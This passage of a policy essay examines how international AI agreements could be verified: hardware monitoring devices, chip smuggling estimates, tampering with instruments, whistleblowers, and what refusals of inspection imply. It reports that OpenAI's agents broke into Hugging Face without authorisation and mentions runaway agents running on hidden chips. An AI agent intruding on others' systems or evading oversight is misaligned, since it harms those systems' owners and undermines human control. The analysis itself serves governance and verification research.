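Aarne and Petrie reject the last method for the guarantee processor, because one bloc could hide a flaw in it that restricted the other's chips. They favour joint design most strongly for the enclosure, where engineers can't prove security mathematically as they sometimes can with software. Duplicating parts costs more, but they think a rise in overhead from, say, 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost would be bearable. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the result if they believed the two would not collude.

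This is a convincing answer to the fear that one side will forge a certificate, but a less convincing one to the fear of remote disablement. If the device locks whenever the two processors disagree, either bloc's processor can stop the AI chip by returning a wrong result. The proposed safeguard for enforcement is to require designated states to jointly approve changes to the device's rules, with a baseline set of rules as a fallback. That would prevent the United States from quietly tightening the limits on chips in China, at least through the official update process.

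A trace meant only to reveal incidents can avoid much of this difficulty because it doesn't need to stop computations. A tamper-evident recorder with no control over the AI chip would give a host state less to fear than a device that enforces a treaty. The host would still have to make sure that the manufacturer had not hidden a shutdown function in the recorder, and it could inspect only a sample of the devices.

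### Agreed facts and unexpected incidents

The way to guard against espionage is to let as little information as possible leave the site. Three proposals would release only agreed facts: FlexHEG's certificates, Cankaya's sealed room inside the prover's data centre, and the jointly checked data centre described by Harack and colleagues. None requires sending model weights or customers' data to a foreign government.

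Harack and colleagues call the underlying problem the transparency-security tradeoff: the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may make it less secure, or its officials may believe it does. They regard this as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements they examined. Confidential checks reduce the difficulty a good deal, but they would still reveal some facts. A verifier that confirms the accounts of a data centre has to know that the data centre exists, roughly where it is and how many chips it holds, which an intelligence agency might consider too much to disclose.

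Incidents pose a further problem because the two sides have to decide in advance which questions the software may answer, and an incident is often something nobody thought to ask about. Throughout the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could truthfully have certified that it was running a declared security test. A broader question, such as whether the model had sent commands to another company's servers, might have revealed the attack. But a truthful answer could also expose intelligence operations or lawful security work, so governments would be less willing to allow the question.

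Better engineering cannot fully answer the political objection in Washington. Aarne and Petrie's mature system needs an international body to set the standard, arrange oversight of production and create a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. They also expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations and report them to that body. Even if the body never saw any model weights, this arrangement would be very close to what Kratsios says the United States will not accept. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could begin with an improvised interim standard, but they expect concerns about attacks on such a system to grow over time.

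Harack and colleagues' ratings help show which steps might come sooner. They judge that states could share knowledge of AI risks under a verifiable agreement today, but with political limitations, because the sender has to accept the risk that the recipient will misuse it. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described before Shenzhen belongs in this category. They judge that states could not yet verify an agreement to detect and respond to computing emergencies. Washington and Beijing could open a telephone line tomorrow, but neither would have a reliable way to check that the other was using it honestly.

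### Weapons and other mobile devices

Harack and colleagues are most pessimistic about detailed rules for mobile devices that contain AI, especially weapons. They rate the verifiability of such rules as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort, because of both technical problems and political sensitivity. An inspector can return to the same data centre every month, but a drone moves, may operate without any connection and might be destroyed in use. Its owner will want to hide where it is and how its software chooses targets. If a record is detailed enough to reveal a malfunction, an enemy might also learn from it how to defeat the drone.

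Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about checking secret military work in data centres. Their favourable conclusion about data-centre rules already takes such work into account. The practical difference is that a fixed site can have guards, sealed equipment and a confidential checking room. They also advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspecting one does not expose the other. A government might follow that advice for new commercial data centres, but it is unlikely to move an existing military one to make inspection easier.

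This leaves a serious gap in any agreement about incidents. If an autonomous weapon fired at the wrong target near a border, the other side would see the damage but might be unable to tell whether the strike was an accident or was ordered. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding concerns such decisions, and Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain weakest in this area.

### Agreeing before anyone knows whose incident it will be

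After an incident, the government responsible has strong reasons to refuse access. Governments therefore have to agree on traces beforehand, when none of them knows whether it will be the victim, a bystander or the one embarrassed. This uncertainty can make agreement easier, much as people buy fire insurance together before anyone knows whose house will burn.

A simple calculation shows when the argument works. Let *p* be the chance that the next serious incident starts in a state's own territory. Let *B* be the benefit of learning about an incident abroad, and *C* the cost of having others learn about one at home that they would otherwise have missed. Leaving aside the cost of the equipment and any secrets it exposes, the state gains from a mutual trace if

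(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *C*.

If an incident is equally likely to start at home or abroad, the benefit to a state of tracing a foreign incident only has to exceed the harm of having a domestic one traced. The benefit has to be more than three times the harm if three incidents in four are likely to start at home. A country with few AI laboratories, such as Brazil, gains easily and might accept such a trace at once, but there would be little there to trace. The United States has most of the leading laboratories and would need a much better reason to accept.

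Accepting traces may harm governments less than they fear. Hugging Face had already published its account of the July intrusion, so an official trace would have added little to OpenAI's embarrassment, and might even have reduced it by alerting the company sooner. A government also benefits from learning what its own companies' systems are doing, particularly if the companies have not noticed. But it can get that benefit from a trace that it requires at home and shares with nobody.

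In their report, Aarne and Petrie model whether comprehensive agreements on AI would be stable, and conclude that they could be under reasonable assumptions. They acknowledge that the model reduces each state's choices and the outcomes to two options. The model also concerns states deciding whether to obey agreed rules, whereas an incident may happen to a government that meant to obey them. Such a government might feel that its own honesty had unfairly exposed it, and its officials would face the consequences. A minister weighing a distant benefit to the country against a possible scandal next year may not put the country's interests first.

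The response to Chernobyl provides some evidence both for and against states accepting such traces. In September 1986, five months after the explosion, states adopted a convention that requires them to notify others of nuclear accidents whose effects may cross a border. The Soviet Union signed it the same day, so the disaster had persuaded even the government it embarrassed to accept a duty to report future accidents. But when a cloud of radioactive ruthenium spread over Europe in 2017, no government used the convention to report an accident.

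A duty and an independent trace together are probably stronger than either alone. If Chinese or American officials expected a trace to expose an AI incident within days, they would have a reason to use the new channel before the other side called them, much as Dobrynin's remark about the cloud gave the Politburo a reason to speak first.

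## Whether the traces would survive deliberate concealment

Officials who think they can defeat a trace have a reason to stay silent about an incident. Most of the designs described so far need some cooperation from the prover, which a determined state could refuse. A trace can fail because the activity happens on undeclared compute, somebody has compromised the instrument, the owner withholds the record, or the available record fits more than one explanation.

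### Activity on undeclared compute

Sensors can only monitor the buildings where they are installed. *How to Catch a GPU* divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that are hidden. It argues that the search for hidden chips will fail first as violations need less computing. Inspectors can monitor each chip in a small cluster as well as in a large one, and as a last resort governments could shut down a monitored site or halt the few factories that make advanced chips. Hidden sites get harder to find as they shrink, because small ones look like ordinary buildings, and there are far more of those to check.

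Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. The figure of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 appears in Tavenner's CSET interview without a named source. The closest match is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its median estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90 per cent chance that the true number lies between 211,000 and 1.09 million. Many of the chips were faster than Nvidia's H100, so together they could do the work of about 660,000 H100s, which would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

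Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started from allegations in criminal charges and press investigations about chips that left legitimate supply chains. These add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the method gave a median estimate of about 530,000. The second used reports from inside China on how many dealers sell banned chips and how many each one sells, and it gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, though some cases appear in both sets of evidence.

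The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Allegations covering 300,000 H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 if investigators found 80 per cent of the smuggled chips, or 3 million if they found 10 per cent. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and uses 25 per cent as its median. Its final range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is narrower, partly because it allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China.

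CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Public documents record very little of this. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, which it concluded almost certainly understates the true volume.

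A small share of the smuggled chips would be enough for a large training run. The 54-day stretch of Llama 3's training described earlier used 16,384 chips, equal to 3.5 per cent of 466,000. But the smuggled chips belong to many buyers, so somebody would have to pool them first. They are also hidden mainly from the United States. Selling them is legal inside China, and the Chinese government could declare them if it joined an agreement. The estimates therefore show that sales records can fail to show where hundreds of thousands of chips end up, but not how many chips China would hide from inspectors.

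Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that verifiers should follow chips from the factory instead of hoping to find secret data centres. They give three reasons:

- Hidden sites may be too small to find. A data centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and several sites of that size might share one training run.
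- The rules are about AI chips, and most data centres don't have any. More than 80 per cent of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to other work. Some also run governments' classified networks, so inspecting them would cause alarm for no benefit.
- The supply chain is narrow. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so monitoring can start there.

This advice can still hold despite the smuggling figures, which count chips that disappeared after their makers had sold them. According to Tavenner's interview, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and smugglers can divert it at each sale. Tracking every new chip from the factory to its final site would close many of those gaps.

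It would not recover the chips that have already vanished. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. These chips will age, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a model needs. Scher and Thiergart cite a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later, so a hidden stock could stay useful for longer than its age suggests. A stolen model or a runaway agent might need only a few hundred chips in any case, and a site that small is very unlikely to stand out.

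### Compromised instruments

On declared compute, the verifier has an instrument in place but must consider who might interfere with it. Ansari distinguishes three tiers of adversary. Commercial companies trying to avoid fees or reporting duties would mostly look for software weaknesses. Chipmakers can in principle address these with protections that already exist in some form. Well-resourced groups outside government could also attack the hardware physically, but only in selected cases. A state could use specialised laboratories to take chips apart and alter them.

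Even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari sees a greater danger that a state could introduce a flaw during design or manufacture, which would then be in every chip of a production run. The paper concludes that the hardware does not have to be unbreakable, as long as cheating costs companies and non-state groups more than compliance and a state that cheats leaves evidence inspectors can find. The IAEA's seals already meet this tamper-evident standard.

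The standard is sensible for a large training run, which would involve many altered chips, but less effective against a small operation. If a state altered 100 chips at a site with 100,000, an inspector who examined 100 at random would have only about a 10 per cent chance of picking an altered one. An intact seal also doesn't show whether the chip already had a flaw when the inspector sealed it.

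Researchers with physical access have defeated current commercial secure hardware. Ansari notes that vendors generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. That is reasonable when a cloud company is protecting one customer from another, but not when a verifier relies on hardware in a building its opponent owns.

Baker and colleagues similarly expect that a determined state could probably circumvent their technical layers, both the features inside chips and the devices outside them, until researchers make substantial progress on several open problems. These include comparing a scan of a chip with its published design, confirming from a cluster's internal traffic that it ran only the declared work, and building small computing clusters that both sides can secure. They could outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but many of the technologies have yet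 to be built or tested. They recommend pilot programmes and red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Planted data is also vulnerable, because a developer that suspects a mark may be able to weaken or remove it.

More capable AI could also make attacks cheaper. Scher and Thiergart quote a security study that describes the most dangerous attackers as roughly equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Very few organisations can mount such an operation today, but a state might use 100,000 AI systems against one target if they match human experts. Defenders could use AI too, but they can't replace a data centre's hardware as quickly as they can update its software. This was speculation in 2024, but OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face without authorisation, so designers of verification equipment should expect AI attackers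 from the start.

### Withheld records

A sound instrument on a declared chip is little help if the owner withholds the record. If the prover refuses to produce the data behind its hashes, the verifier knows that a record exists and which period it covers, but not what it contains. The IAEA was in much the same position when Iran withheld its centrifuge recordings. A government can also forbid a company to hand over its logs, even if the company wants to clear its name.

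The side that detects an incident may also withhold evidence. Epoch AI mentions a case in which the United States held server shipments to a suspected front company long before criminal charges made the case public. Investigators often have good reasons to delay, and an intelligence agency may never reveal what it knows, for fear of exposing its source. Two governments could therefore know about an AI incident while the countries it affected knew nothing.

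### Ambiguous records

In November 2026, analysts at Unemployment Labs found a trace in model weights that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had published themselves. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes how they recovered remnants of the weights' starting values, which training had changed, and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose export to China the United States restricts. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation. Unemployment Labs confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

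This trace shares several strengths with the fallout from Chernobyl. The companies presumably left it by accident, it crossed borders with the models, and any laboratory with the skill can download the weights and repeat the analysis. But it identifies only the hardware that created the weights. Unemployment Labs concludes that this supports the inference that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips, but does not prove it.

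The trace also doesn't show where the chips were. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) mentions that Chinese companies may have access to such chips in overseas data centres. In April, Epoch AI described that arrangement as generally legal, with some restrictions. The Commerce Department's rule against it came only four days after the analysis appeared. The same pattern in the weights could therefore come from smuggled chips or lawfully rented ones. Renting is common enough to be a serious alternative. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

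Trade figures are ambiguous for other reasons. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain this gap if smugglers lied to Malaysian officials but had no need to lie to Chinese ones. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port.

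A shortfall in a chip count can be just as hard to interpret. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia could account for the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. According to Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of the other 50,000 went to China.

No single piece of this evidence is conclusive, but together they make large-scale smuggling very hard to doubt. A mistake in analysing model weights would not also create a gap in Malaysia's export figures.

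### Independent layers, including people

Verification schemes can use the same principle by combining methods that fail for different reasons. Baker and colleagues propose six layers, of which three are technical (security features in the chips, network taps and analog sensors) and three depend on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence).

A simple example shows what redundancy buys. Suppose a violation has a 40 per cent chance of escaping each of three layers. If the layers fail independently, the chance that it escapes all of them is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent. With six such layers the chance is only 0.4 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that the government makes one decision that defeats every layer at once. With three layers, the chance of escape becomes

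0.3 + 0.7 × 0.064 ≈ 34 per cent.

With six layers it is still just over 30 per cent, and no number of extra layers can bring it any lower.

A state can defeat all three technical layers by moving the work to an undeclared site or barring the inspectors. Adding a third device to a building that already has two makes cheating there harder, but it doesn't prevent either of these. People can help, since the staff of a hidden site know that it exists.

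| Layer | Could it reveal an undeclared site? | Could the host government stop it? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Rarely, because someone must collect the record | Yes, by refusing access | Security against a hostile state |
| Network taps | No | Yes, by refusing or removing them | Much of the technology is untested |
| Analog sensors | No | Yes, by refusing or removing them | They need trusted computers for the analysis |
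| Whistleblower programmes | Yes | Partly, by threatening staff | The number and loyalty of those involved |
| Interviews | Yes, if the interviewer knows whom to ask | Yes, by refusing them | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Yes | Not directly | Other countries can't easily check it |

Several proposals would make more use of people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels, including anonymous ones, for reporting secret AI projects. Intelligence agencies could also look for unusual hiring or chip rentals in financial records, and interview researchers and the people close to them.

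*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would protect whistleblowers and allow challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site that a member suspects. The treaty's technical body would get its intelligence mainly from members, and the United States and China would also carry out independent checks. The commentary suggests that some people inside a secret project may be frightened enough by the technology to report it, and that this possibility could deter cheating.

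A secret is much harder to keep when many people know it. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 87 per cent with 200 people but only 18 per cent with 20. A long training run is therefore more likely to be reported than an accident that a handful of engineers discover one night. Fewer people might also know the secret if AI agents take over work that used to need large teams.

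Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The more cautious view seems right for a state that can punish a whistleblower's family, because one credible threat may silence the whole staff. Even so, both methods need little new technology, so governments could start using them years before the chips and sensors are ready.

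### From detection to admission

Verifiers will often have to decide what a refusal means. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a failure to cooperate as a breach. Other states could also presume that it indicates a more serious violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. Treating a refusal as a breach is fairly simple if the prover had clearly promised to provide the record, but presuming a more serious violation is riskier because honest states also have secrets.

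Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a state has broken the agreement, and that a guilty state would refuse an inspection 80 per cent of the time. If an innocent state would refuse 20 per cent of the time to protect its secrets, a refusal raises the probability of guilt only to

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17 per cent.

If the inspection is so confidential that an innocent state would refuse it only 2 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the probability of guilt to 68 per cent. Technology that protects a state's secrets therefore makes a refusal stronger evidence of guilt.

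A missing record is usually weaker evidence than a refusal, because equipment breaks down. It is stronger evidence if the gap coincides with another sign and the host then rejects a visit. Several Russian monitoring stations stopped transmitting within days of the 2019 explosion, which was more suspicious than any single failure would have been.

The presumption of guilt can go badly wrong, as it did in Iraq. The Iraqi government obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors for years, and American and British leaders took this as a sign that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a 2004 British inquiry on the methods agencies use to find covert weapons programmes. The same inquiry found that the British government had not made the limits of its intelligence on Iraq clear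 enough to the public.

Frequent false alarms would make a prover's refusal to answer one weaker evidence of guilt, because even an honest prover would eventually tire of answering them. Published error rates are scarce, and Ansari found no study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. The H200 experiment described earlier produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A rate based on one alarm is very uncertain, but if it held for each chip at a 10,000-chip site, the verifier would receive about 800,000 false alarms a month. Engineers could presumably reduce that number a great deal by combining signals, but until they do, a guilty prover can dismiss a correct alarm as another mistake.

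Even a correct finding may not produce an admission. In 1986, people who had never seen a radiation detector understood that fallout from Chernobyl might be in their milk. Only specialists can interpret a mismatched hash or a p-value of 10⁻⁵⁵, and some of them may work for a rival government or company. Such evidence also doesn't show the public that they are in danger. A government can dismiss it as an error or a smear with little risk, because few voters or foreign ministers could judge it for themselves. Radiation readings don't always force an admission either, as Russia's denials over the 2017 ruthenium cloud show.

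Specialist evidence is more persuasive if people outside the dispute can check it. The model weights that Unemployment Labs studied are public, so a university in Brazil or India could repeat the analysis without relying on Washington. Outsiders can check much less when a test needs a secret key or a sealed log.

A victim who speaks publicly may put more pressure on a developer to share evidence than a better test would. After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI had to consider its customers and the courts, but a secret government laboratory would have had far less reason to supply its half of the evidence.
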